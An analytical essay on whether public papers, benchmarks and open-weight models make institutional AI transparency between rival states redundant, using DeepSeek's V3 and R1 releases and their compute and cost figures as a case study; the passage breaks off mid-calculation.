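# Whether open publication and public model releases make institutional AI transparency redundant

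## The claim that public sources are enough

Governments try to assess rival states' progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A government that overestimates a rival may rush its own programme and skimp on safety, while one that underestimates a rival may have to abandon its plans. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear weapons, and eventually agreed to exchange data and admit inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one of several proposals for a similar arrangement for AI. But AI is far more public than missiles were. Companies publish research, compete on shared tests and in many cases let anyone download their models. If rival governments can already learn what they need from these sources, a formal arrangement would be unnecessary.

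A state can learn about a rival's AI in three ways. The public record is everything the state can obtain without anyone's agreement, including papers, test scores, released models, company statements, press reports and leaks. Unilateral assessment is the state's own study of the rival, through testing, analysis or espionage, without the rival's cooperation. An institutional channel is an arrangement in which states or developers agree to supply information under set rules, for instance through declarations, notices, inspections or joint tests. *Promoting Peace with Information*, by the political scientist Dan Lindley (2006), makes much the same distinctions for military affairs. In it, "ambient" transparency comes from the press, trade, travel and universities, "unilateral" transparency comes mostly from satellites and spies, and "cooperative" transparency comes from agreements.

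### The claim and its nearest holders

The strongest version of the claim starts from the reasons AI developers already have to show what they can do. Good researchers want to publish, and prefer employers who let them. Customers compare scores, so companies report them. A model that anyone can download attracts users. All this information comes out without a treaty, and outsiders can check much of it themselves. On this view, a government that carefully reads the publications and tests the models already knows what an official declaration would contain, and knows it from evidence that no diplomat has edited. A rival would also hide from a treaty partner whatever it hides from the public, so an official channel would add nothing new.

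Nobody seems to have defended this argument in full, though its parts are easy to find. Among works on AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) comes closest to the claim that openness does what an institution would do. It distinguishes openness about a developer's science and code, its systems' capabilities, and its goals and plans. Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities gives outsiders foresight, which helps societies prepare and helps governments see when and where they would have to step in to keep control of advanced AI.

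Bostrom does not go as far as claiming that public sources are enough. He thinks foresight depends on openness about capabilities, goals and plans, while code and technical detail may contribute less. In a note, he suggests having a trusted neutral third party monitor progress at different organisations, which would effectively be an institutional channel. He also points out that an openness policy is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI if the developer can reverse it. The same surely holds for information, since a state that relies on its rival's releases has no assurance that the rival will keep publishing them.

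Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made another part of the argument at a company event in November 2023. He said that those who do AI research in secret fall behind, the business news site Verdict reported. If he was right, states need not worry much about a hidden project leading the field, because it would not keep its lead. But LeCun was arguing for his own company's practice of giving models away, and later evidence is mixed at best. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says that Chinese laboratories, with some exceptions, publish the details of their models. It still gives a narrow lead to the top American models, most of which come from more secretive companies.

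Government policy also gives the claim some support. The American and Chinese AI action plans both call for open models, according to *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Outsiders already make use of open models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) compares the capabilities of four Chinese model families that anyone can download, and the comparison required no agreement between states.

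The best theoretical support for this claim comes from Lindley's study of what United Nations missions and diplomatic forums add to what adversaries know about each other. Lindley found that they add most where other information is scarce. In Cambodia in the early 1990s, voters had few news sources, and some feared that the pencils in the polling booths held radio beacons. UN broadcasts helped to calm such rumours, and turnout reached 90 percent. On the Golan Heights, UN observers had far more trouble adding anything because the two armies already knew a lot about each other. AI, with its steady flow of papers and models, looks more like the Golan than like Cambodia. However, Lindley also found that the Golan inspectors lacked the staff, procedures and equipment to monitor the arms limits properly, so they may have added little as much because of weak inspection as because the armies were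 already well informed.

### Four public sources

Papers are the oldest public source. Universities and companies publish them, and developers often release a technical report with a new model. These publications can show which methods a rival has mastered, which problems its researchers think are worth working on, and who works with whom. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, so they also share much of this knowledge in person.

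Companies choose what to leave out of their publications. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (February 2024) reports that when its reporter asked the head of a major AI company whether the firm would publish its discoveries, the answer was plainly no. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) describes a more selective practice, in which companies readily publish their safety research but guard their training data and the structure of their models. A rival that reads only papers will therefore learn least about the commercially important work.

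Benchmarks are standard sets of scored tasks, produced by universities, companies or independent testing groups. Who runs the test matters a great deal. A self-reported benchmark is a score that the model's own developer chose and published, and the developer can pick tests its model does well on or settings that raise its score. The questions may also have appeared in the model's training data, in which case the score partly measures memory. A held-out benchmark guards against this by keeping its questions private. Even then, a score only shows how a model does on that test, and inferring military or economic usefulness from it requires judgement.

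Open weights give outsiders much more to work with. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and test the model. A foreign government can secretly test it with its own questions, including ones about weapons or cyberattacks that no developer would put on a public leaderboard. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* mentions that American and British officials have done so with recent Chinese models. The public can use a closed model only through the developer's service, so testers work on the developer's terms and may lose access at any time. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model that is used only inside the company or by a few chosen partners.

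A model's weights do not contain the means of making them. Techstrong TV's *When the Have-Nots Become the Haves*, a trade commentary, calls a set of weights a "frozen artifact" and says the developer keeps the training data, software pipelines, evaluation methods and the staff's accumulated know-how. These are the parts that matter most to a state trying to judge how fast its rival will move next.

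Compute figures are the fourth source. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers sometimes state it; otherwise, researchers can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run, and the share of that speed the chips reached in practice. An error in any of these four numbers carries through to the estimate. Sales records, press leaks and remarks by executives fill some of the gaps. For example, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites leading Chinese AI founders who say a shortage of compute leaves China about two years behind the United States. This is useful evidence, but founders who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage.

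### Hard to fake upwards, easy to hold back

A released model is strong evidence because sceptics can test it on new problems. A company can exaggerate in a paper or inflate a score, but it can hardly fake the results of those tests. The only deception left is to pass off someone else's work, or a close copy of it, as the company's own.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains why this kind of evidence is persuasive. A signal is informative to a rival only if it is costly in a way that might deter a weaker state from sending it. Releasing a capable open model easily meets that condition, since a weaker developer would have no such model to release.

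In the other direction there is no such protection. A developer can keep its best system to itself, release a smaller or older one, or strip out a dangerous ability before publication. Call the ability of the developer's best system *c*, that of its best released model *r*, and the ability that an outside tester manages to draw out of the released model *m*. On fresh questions the three stand in a fixed order:

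*m* ≤ *r* ≤ *c*

Testers observe only *m*, the capability they measure. Careful testing with better prompts and tools brings *m* closer to *r*, what the released model can do, but it can't reveal the gap between *r* and *c*, what the developer can do. A release therefore gives only a lower bound on *c*.

Relying on public releases distorts comparisons most. If one country's developers publish everything they have while another's hold back a year's progress, their released models may look equal, and an analyst who ranks the countries by those models will conclude that they are tied. To correct the ranking, the analyst needs to know each side's release practices, which can't be learned from the models.

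### Five kinds of information

States have five kinds of question, and the public record is much more useful for answering some than others.

| What a state wants to know | A typical question | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present capability | Can the rival's best system break into well-defended networks? | Tests of released models, benchmark scores |
| Coming capability | What will its systems do a year from now? | The trend of past releases, papers |
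| Inputs | How many advanced chips does it have, and who uses them? | Compute figures, sales records, leaks |
| Conduct | Do its developers test for dangers and protect the weights from theft? | Safety papers, company statements |
| Intentions | Would it exploit a lead, or keep to a limit it had accepted? | Speeches, strategy documents |

The redundancy claim is most convincing on present capability, but even there public releases establish only a lower bound on what a developer can do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from May 2025, still lists the state of Chinese AI capabilities among its open questions, despite everything Chinese laboratories had released by then. Public information about inputs is patchier because data centres, unlike models, cannot be released for download. Public sources also reveal only part of a developer's conduct. A tester can find out whether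 a released model refuses dangerous requests, but not whether the developer ran its safety tests before or after deciding to release it. Papers and weights reveal almost nothing about a developer's intentions.

Public models also give the two countries unequal visibility. The US government can download leading Chinese models, while the Chinese government can use most of the best American ones only through a paid service, if at all. The same research agenda raises the possibility that American secrecy might leave China unable to tell that the United States was building human-level AI. Writers who think open models give both countries visibility tend to be considering what the United States can see.

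### Why institutions might still add something

The opposing theory predates the AI debate. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1982) asked why states build standing international arrangements when they could strike a bargain whenever they need one. Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, he identified three conditions that would together make such arrangements unnecessary: clear legal liability, perfect information, and bargaining that takes no money or effort. Even a perfect public record would meet only the second condition. An institutional channel might still be useful for settling who must answer for an accident, or for sparing officials the work of starting each negotiation from scratch.

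Keohane also specifies what information states lack. To enter an agreement, a government needs to know not only the other side's resources but also how it judges the situation, what it intends, how strongly it cares, and whether it will keep its word when circumstances turn against it. In his words, governments must "know their partners, not merely know *about* them". Nearly everything in the public record of AI is knowledge *about* the other side. Keohane also warned that diplomats train to convey exactly what they wish to convey, so a channel has to provide more than talk.

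Fearon shows why talk is not enough. Suppose two states quarrel over a prize worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain it would win, each expects to gain $80 from war and will accept no less in a bargain. Their demands total $160, so no division of the prize can satisfy both. Some leaders' expectations clash like this because they have private information about their forces or plans. Both sides would gain by sharing it and avoiding the war. But each also wants a good bargain, so a state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or conceal it so that the enemy cannot prepare. Its rival knows that if an announcement alone could soften its demands, every state would make one, strong or weak, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it.

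For AI, this argument weakens the case for relying on the public record, because a rival's releases contain only what it chose to release or failed to hide. It applies equally to a channel that only collects declarations, but less to inspections, joint tests and penalties for false statements, which make lying harder or riskier. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and puts more weight on his other cause of war, the inability of states to bind themselves to a bargain, which could remain a problem even for two perfectly informed rivals.

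### When a channel is redundant

A channel is redundant when it would change no belief or decision of a state that already uses the public record and its own assessments. In the language of probability, let *H* be some proposition about the rival, say that it has an unreleased model far better than its released ones. Let *E* be all the evidence the state has already, and *R* the report that arrives through the channel. On that proposition the report is redundant if

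P(*H* | *E*, *R*) = P(*H* | *E*)

that is, if the state holds *H* exactly as likely after the report as before. This can happen because *E* already contained everything in *R*, which is what the redundancy claim asserts. It can also happen because the state does not believe a word of *R*, as in Fearon's case of the costless announcement. The cure for disbelief is a better channel, with some means of checking, whereas nothing will cure duplication. A report that merely confirms a suspicion is not redundant, either: moving from 60 to 95 percent confidence is a change of belief, and often one on which a decision hangs. And a single channel may be redundant on benchmark scores while it adds a great deal on chips.

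The definition assumes that a state uses what is public, which takes work. CSET's *Open-Source Intelligence Is Indispensable for Countering Threats* cites research by William Hannas estimating that China employs 100,000 analysts to search the world for scientific and technical developments. *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, by Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, proposed an American center for this work and noted that the world's scientific literature had grown tenfold since 1980. A government surprised by something its analysts could have read needs more or better analysts, and its surprise proves little about the worth of a channel. The first question about the shock over the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 is therefore whether analysts could already have read about what caused it.

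A channel could provide useful new information and still make a technology race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a formal model of states racing to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology, in which each state can gain speed by giving up safety. In the model, when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states that find themselves far apart compete less, but states that find themselves level compete harder and take more risks.

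## DeepSeek V3 and R1: what was public before the surprise of January 2025

American technology shares fell heavily on Monday 27 January 2025, after investors took in the news that DeepSeek, a Chinese company few of them knew, had come close to the best American AI models at what seemed a fraction of the cost. Senior officials in Washington also said they were surprised. Yet DeepSeek had been publishing papers and downloadable models for more than a year. If public sources are ever enough, they should have been enough here, because few developers have published more.

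### The public trail

Liang Wenfeng, who ran the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023. He had begun collecting Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an essay from Stanford University. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in the national security news site The Cipher Brief, describes glowing profiles by Chinese journalists from 2023. The profiles covered the company's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and understand as broadly as a person, and reported that it was building a 1,950-square-metre office in the Zhongguancun technology district.

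Angelo Calvello, an investment consultant writing in Institutional Investor, counts more than ten papers that DeepSeek published before January 2025, along with posts on X and YouTube from October 2023.

DeepSeek-V2 was the release that impressed specialists. This large language model came out on 6 May 2024 with open weights and a detailed paper. A day later, in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, a note from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2024) judged it better and cheaper to run than Meta's Llama 3 70B, and estimated that it took a fifth of the compute to train. They stressed that DeepSeek had not copied Western designs. They also wrote that Chinese companies "are now competitive as well", and that DeepSeek's paper was probably the best of the year for the amount of detail it shared.

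Within a week, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, gave a similar verdict in issue 372 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2024). He took the technical detail as proof that DeepSeek's team deeply understood the infrastructure needed to train ambitious models. He predicted that "Made in China" would come to apply to AI models as it already did to electric cars and drones.

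General business news began covering DeepSeek over the summer. Calvello cites a Bloomberg column reporting that the developers of DeepSeek's coding model claimed to beat competitors at a fraction of the cost, despite American limits on chip sales. He also cites a *Financial Times* article in which the chief scientist of an American start-up called the architecture of a DeepSeek model "very unique". V2's low prices set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. In a long July interview with the Chinese technology site 36Kr, Liang said that Chinese AI would not follow others forever.

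In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Ten weeks later, on 20 November, DeepSeek released a rival, R1-Lite-Preview. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks and promised open models soon. Maginative's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI With New Reasoning Model* (2024) noted that the company had supplied no model card, detailed benchmarks or account of the training. But anyone could ask the model up to 50 questions a day.

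DeepSeek released V3, its general-purpose model, just after Christmas 2024, with open weights and a long technical report. It released R1, the finished reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, also with open weights and a paper.

The market fell a week after that. Mok puts Nvidia's loss on 27 January at $589 billion of market value, or 18 percent, with a recovery of about 9 percent the next day. Investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. But the low training cost that alarmed them had been public for a month. The technology newsletter Stratechery pointed out on the day of the fall that the cost figures had come out with V3, and many of the breakthroughs behind V3 with V2. Little had been added to the technical record since 20 January, but the audience had grown. Within days of the release, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded app in more than 120 countries.

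### What the papers disclosed

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how DeepSeek built a very large model that takes little computation to run for its size. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 percent, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). An ordinary, "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token.

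The saving comes from splitting most layers of the model into many small networks called experts. Each such layer of V3 has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 routed experts, of which eight process any given token. Let *u* be the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the layer, and let *e*ᵢ be a similar list that represents expert *i*. The layer first scores how well each expert suits the token:

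*s*ᵢ = sigmoid(*u* · *e*ᵢ)

The sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The layer picks the eight experts with the highest scores and divides each of those scores by their sum, which gives weights *g*ᵢ that add up to 1. The output is then

*u* + *F*shared(*u*) + Σ *g*ᵢ *F*ᵢ(*u*)

where *F* stands for what an expert computes and the sum runs over the chosen eight. The other 248 experts do nothing for that token and cost no arithmetic.

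A well-known weakness of this design is that the model may send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects only which eight experts the layer selects. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The company published results from test runs with and without this method, along with learning rates, batch sizes, the design of its chip cluster and its way of training with low-precision numbers. A foreign laboratory could learn a good deal of practical engineering from these details.

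The report also compares V3 with two leading American models of the time. DeepSeek reported the benchmark results itself and used the American models through their developers' paid services.

| Test | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, % correct) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, % correct) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile) | 51.6 | 23.6 | 20.3 |
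| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, % solved) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA (facts, % correct) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

V3 was well ahead of GPT-4o and Claude in mathematics and contest programming, behind Claude in practical software work, and behind both in factual knowledge. DeepSeek's V3 report partly explains the mathematical strength, since it mentions that "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" generated V3's training examples for mathematics, coding and logic. A careful reader therefore knew by the end of December that R1 existed and that its developers thought it good enough to help train another model.

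The R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes how to train a model to reason with very little human help. DeepSeek gave V3's base model problems whose answers a computer can check and rewarded it for correct answers, instead of using the usual method of having a model imitate many worked solutions. A program compared answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran the model's code for coding problems on test cases. DeepSeek avoided using a second AI model to judge these answers because, in long training runs, a model tends to find ways to earn rewards from such a judge without answering correctly.

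Training proceeded in small steps, using an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer *i* received a reward *r*ᵢ, which was higher if the answer was correct. The algorithm then measured how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

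Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, with limits on how far one step can move it. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. GRPO compares each answer with the group's mean, whereas older methods needed a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer would be.

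The first result was a model called R1-Zero. The January paper, which Stratechery quotes, reports that the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training, and a later version of the paper gives the final score as 77.9 percent. R1-Zero learned to check its work and start again after a mistake without being taught to do either. Its answers grew longer, but they mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. To produce R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning and added further rounds of training for general usefulness. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 matched the full version of o1.

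Much of this was also public before 20 January. V3's report had described rewards based on checkable answers and given the GRPO formula, citing the earlier paper that introduced it.

DeepSeek mostly left out information about data. In the section on V3's training data, it named no sources. It gave a total of 14.8 trillion tokens, called them "high-quality and diverse", and added that the share of mathematics and code had gone up. Clark had noticed the same gap in the V2 paper and called it common practice. The January R1 paper also lacked any figures for cost or hardware, according to Heise's *Deepseek-R1*. V3's report gave these figures, but only for the final training run, and a long argument followed about how much the company had really spent and how many chips it had.

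### Who was surprised, and by what

The Cipher Brief reports that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek, as did many leading American developers. President Trump called it "a wake-up call", though he also welcomed the prospect of the same results for less money. In *DeepSeek*, a collection of comments from the Council on Foreign Relations, Froman (2025) writes that the company's chatbot stunned many researchers and investors.

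Officials' public statements are an imperfect guide to what their agencies knew, since most intelligence work is classified. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. But if anyone in the intelligence agencies understood what DeepSeek had achieved, the warning either did not reach top officials or made little impression on them.

Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told senior US officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with defence and intelligence officials (Washington Times, 2025). R1 came five months later, within the forecast range, but Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to catch up.

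Chinese officials may not have been much better informed. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, wrote in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that DeepSeek had shown that China was less far behind than the world "and, probably, many Chinese officials" had thought. This is one expert's passing remark, offered without evidence, but it would fit Mok's view that the state probably did not plan DeepSeek's rise, unlike Huawei's work on chips, which many regard as state-backed.

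Specialist analysts were much less surprised. SemiAnalysis had called Chinese companies competitive in May 2024. In *DeepSeek Debates*, published in the week of the market fall, the firm wrote that it was "not surprised" to see a newer model match an older one with less compute, since GPT-4o was by then eight months old and AI costs always fall quickly. Stratechery had covered R1 calmly the week before, and its author admitted that he had misjudged the reaction far more than the technology, though the low costs were a big surprise to him. The specialists had the general picture right, but none of the notes from May 2024 predicted that DeepSeek would be the first to match OpenAI's reasoning models, which did not yet exist.

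### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of a missed warning. Before the Japanese attack of December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and the army and navy had many other signs that war was near. Wohlstetter called clues to a particular danger "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading information around them "noise". She argued that the United States had plenty of signals. But they also fitted an attack on the Soviet Union or South-East Asia, and officials interpreted them according to what they already expected, so the relevant ones stood out only after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

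The surprise of January 2025 fits this account. China had many AI companies, most of which published impressive scores, and American observers had firm expectations. Calvello blames the surprise on the beliefs that the American lead was too large to close, that whoever raised the most capital would win, and that export controls on chips would hold China back. Someone who believed all this had a reason to dismiss each new sign from DeepSeek as hype.

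A similar surprise came in September 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Policymakers in Washington were shocked and tightened chip controls. But Stratechery recalls that SMIC had made such a chip a year earlier, and that people who followed chip production knew its existing machines could do it. As with DeepSeek, policymakers lacked the relevant facts that specialists had.

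Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. The Cipher Brief suggests that analysts could have found DeepSeek by following Chinese policy, since its home city of Hangzhou runs the country's largest computing-voucher scheme, worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year to model developers. But many companies could get vouchers, flattering press profiles and large offices, so an analyst who flagged every firm with these features would have raised many false alarms. The V2 paper and the R1-Lite preview were much better signals, because few companies could have produced them.

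Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, show how much a patient reader could have learned about DeepSeek just from the names on its papers. They used a free research catalogue to look up the careers of the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had never studied or worked outside China, and only 49 had ever had a link to an American institution. The 31 people who had worked on all five papers were better established than press reports of untested youngsters implied, with a median citation count of 501, against 338 for the team behind OpenAI's o1. Zegart and Johnston call DeepSeek an "early-warning indicator". They collected their data in February 2025, but four of the five papers had come out before the January surprise, and a government analyst could have done most of the work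 in December.

So attention did fail, and on capability the failure was avoidable.

### Was it transparency?

The opposite reading is that this kind of evidence should not be called transparency. It was scattered across Chinese news sites, code repositories, newsletters and discussion boards, and nobody vouched for it. The most important claims about DeepSeek came from the company itself, so an official who ignored them was perhaps being prudent.

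*DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a LessWrong post from the day of the R1-Lite preview, shows how hard the announcement was to interpret. Its writer hardly knew the company and had thought Chinese developers were at least a year behind. The post said that Chinese companies tended to game benchmarks more than the leading Western ones, although DeepSeek had no record of it. The writer no longer knew what to think and hoped that others would test the model.

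Some people tried the model the same day. One commenter found it exactly as good as o1-preview at school competition mathematics, and so doubted that DeepSeek had gamed its scores, at least in mathematics. The same person found it noticeably worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story.

Some invented numbers show how much difference such a test makes. Suppose an official gives a 10 percent chance that DeepSeek has really matched o1-preview in mathematics. A company that had done so would very probably announce it (say 90 percent), but one that had not might make the same claim anyway (say 30 percent). After the announcement the official should believe it with a probability of

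(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

which is still more likely false than true. Now suppose a colleague tries the model on fresh problems, on which a genuine equal would do well 90 percent of the time and an impostor 5 percent. The same calculation, starting from 25 percent, gives 86 percent. The announcement alone justified some doubt. An afternoon with a free chatbot would have removed most of it, and no agreement with China was necessary.

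The complaint about unvouched evidence is therefore weak where outsiders can run their own tests, but much stronger on the matters that DeepSeek left out of its papers. By the end of January, R1 had drawn worldwide attention and anyone could download it, yet commentators could not settle what it proved because the necessary facts were not public. Some thought that DeepSeek must have relied on a hidden supply of advanced chips, and that export controls were working. Others thought it had shown how to manage with few chips, and that the controls were a mistake. Rush Doshi, who described these two camps in Froman's collection, added that there was a lot "we still don't know".

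Peer review, a modest kind of institution, brought out some of the missing details eight months later. DeepSeek submitted the R1 paper to the journal *Nature*, which published it in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company responded to the referees' comments by adding technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and information about safety. The published documents also gave R1's training cost for the first time. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists the reinforcement learning problems by type, including 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science, and acknowledges that attackers can get R1 to produce dangerous material such as plans for making explosives.

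OpenAI researchers reportedly believed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. In response to the referees, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but thought that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work had shown that copying was unnecessary.

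Peer review met the main condition for an institutional channel because DeepSeek agreed to answer outsiders' questions under rules it had not written. The review added information missing from the public record, so it was not redundant on those points. But it was slow, and DeepSeek took part voluntarily, for prestige. The referees could not inspect the training data, which DeepSeek has still not published, so they had to rely on DeepSeek's account of it.

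### What Americans recommended afterwards

The House of Representatives' select committee on China investigated DeepSeek and published its recommendations in April 2025. Many concerned tighter export controls, but a second set dealt with strategic surprise, meaning an unexpected advance by a rival that upsets decision-makers' plans. The committee called the government's existing approach piecemeal. It wanted the Commerce Department and other agencies to monitor China's progress towards highly advanced AI by identifying the organisations, researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks most important to that progress. It also wanted national security agencies to include AI in their war games and prepare contingency plans. Finally, it proposed that agencies work with American companies on standard benchmarks and test advanced models for safety and security.

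The Cipher Brief proposes changes to how the intelligence agencies organise their work. The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the government, would report every year on the technologies that matter most, and a small existing office would become a centre for economic and technological intelligence. Another suggestion, which addresses the January failure directly, concerns the heavy bureaucratic hurdles that American intelligence analysts must clear to talk to an American AI company. The hurdles exist because the agencies treat such a conversation as foreign intelligence collection. The people who understood DeepSeek best worked in private firms, so the government had made it difficult for its analysts to consult them.

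Private groups have since gathered much more from the public record. In June 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, published the addresses, operating status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centres, as The Washington Times reported.

The committee and The Cipher Brief both proposed unilateral assessment, and neither proposed asking China for anything. This seems right for the failure they were addressing, because nobody had the job of reading the papers, trying the models and getting the findings heard. A standing office with that job would have helped with V2 in May 2024, and again in November, when DeepSeek said what it was about to release.

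### Would a channel between governments have helped?

Even if the United States and China had agreed by 2024 to tell each other about important advances in AI, China's representatives could have passed on only what their government knew and thought important. If Webster is right, many of the relevant officials did not expect much of DeepSeek either. An honest Chinese briefing in the autumn of 2024 would probably have focused on larger companies and state-supported projects, and might well have strengthened the American belief that China was far behind. DeepSeek was a small private company following its founder's plans, and a channel between governments works best for programmes that governments run, as they did with missiles.

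A rule that required developers themselves to report would not have depended on officials' judgement. Most such rules apply above a threshold of training compute, however, and V3 used little of it. A standard estimate allows six operations for each active parameter and each token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

President Biden's executive order on AI, in force until January 2025, required American developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about thirty times what V3 used. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty that used either threshold would not have covered V3, because of the same efficiency that made DeepSeek alarming. The negotiators could have chosen a lower threshold, but it would have produced many more declarations and more noise.

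A duty to announce new models in advance would have covered R1 whatever its size, but DeepSeek had voluntarily given two months' public notice. An official notice might have had more effect than a post on the company's website, since somebody in Washington would have had to read it and reply. That is an advantage if the government tends to overlook things, but the notice would have been redundant if the government already followed the public record closely.

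More reading could not, however, have resolved the dispute over distillation. The House committee concluded, partly from private evidence supplied by OpenAI, that DeepSeek had very probably copied the abilities of American models. DeepSeek denied this to *Nature*'s referees. The answer matters to a rival judging the company, because a developer that reached this level by itself can be expected to keep advancing, while one that depends on copying will tend to stay behind the models it copies. Neither R1's weights nor its paper can settle the question. An inspector with access to the training data and the records of the training runs probably could, but DeepSeek would have had little reason to admit one, and an inspection of how it trained R1 would have come too late to warn anybody of the January surprise.

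## DeepSeek's chips and training costs: published, leaked and estimated figures

A figure of $5.6 million alarmed investors in January 2025, and many took it to be the cost of creating DeepSeek V3. It comes from a small table in DeepSeek's own report, and anyone can check the arithmetic, but it covers only one training run of that model. Outsiders have had to estimate how many chips DeepSeek has, what it spent on them and how much computing power China has in total, and their estimates often differ by a factor of two or more.

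### What the $5.6 million covers

Developers train AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the United States restricted sales of the company's best chips there in October 2022. The H800 calculates as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* measures the work in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

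| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so the total is what renting the same chips for the final run would have cost, not what the company spent.

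The GPU-hours can be tested against the size of the model. The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by the number of seconds the chips spent on pre-training gives the speed at which each chip must have worked:

3.3 × 10²⁴ / (2.664 million × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

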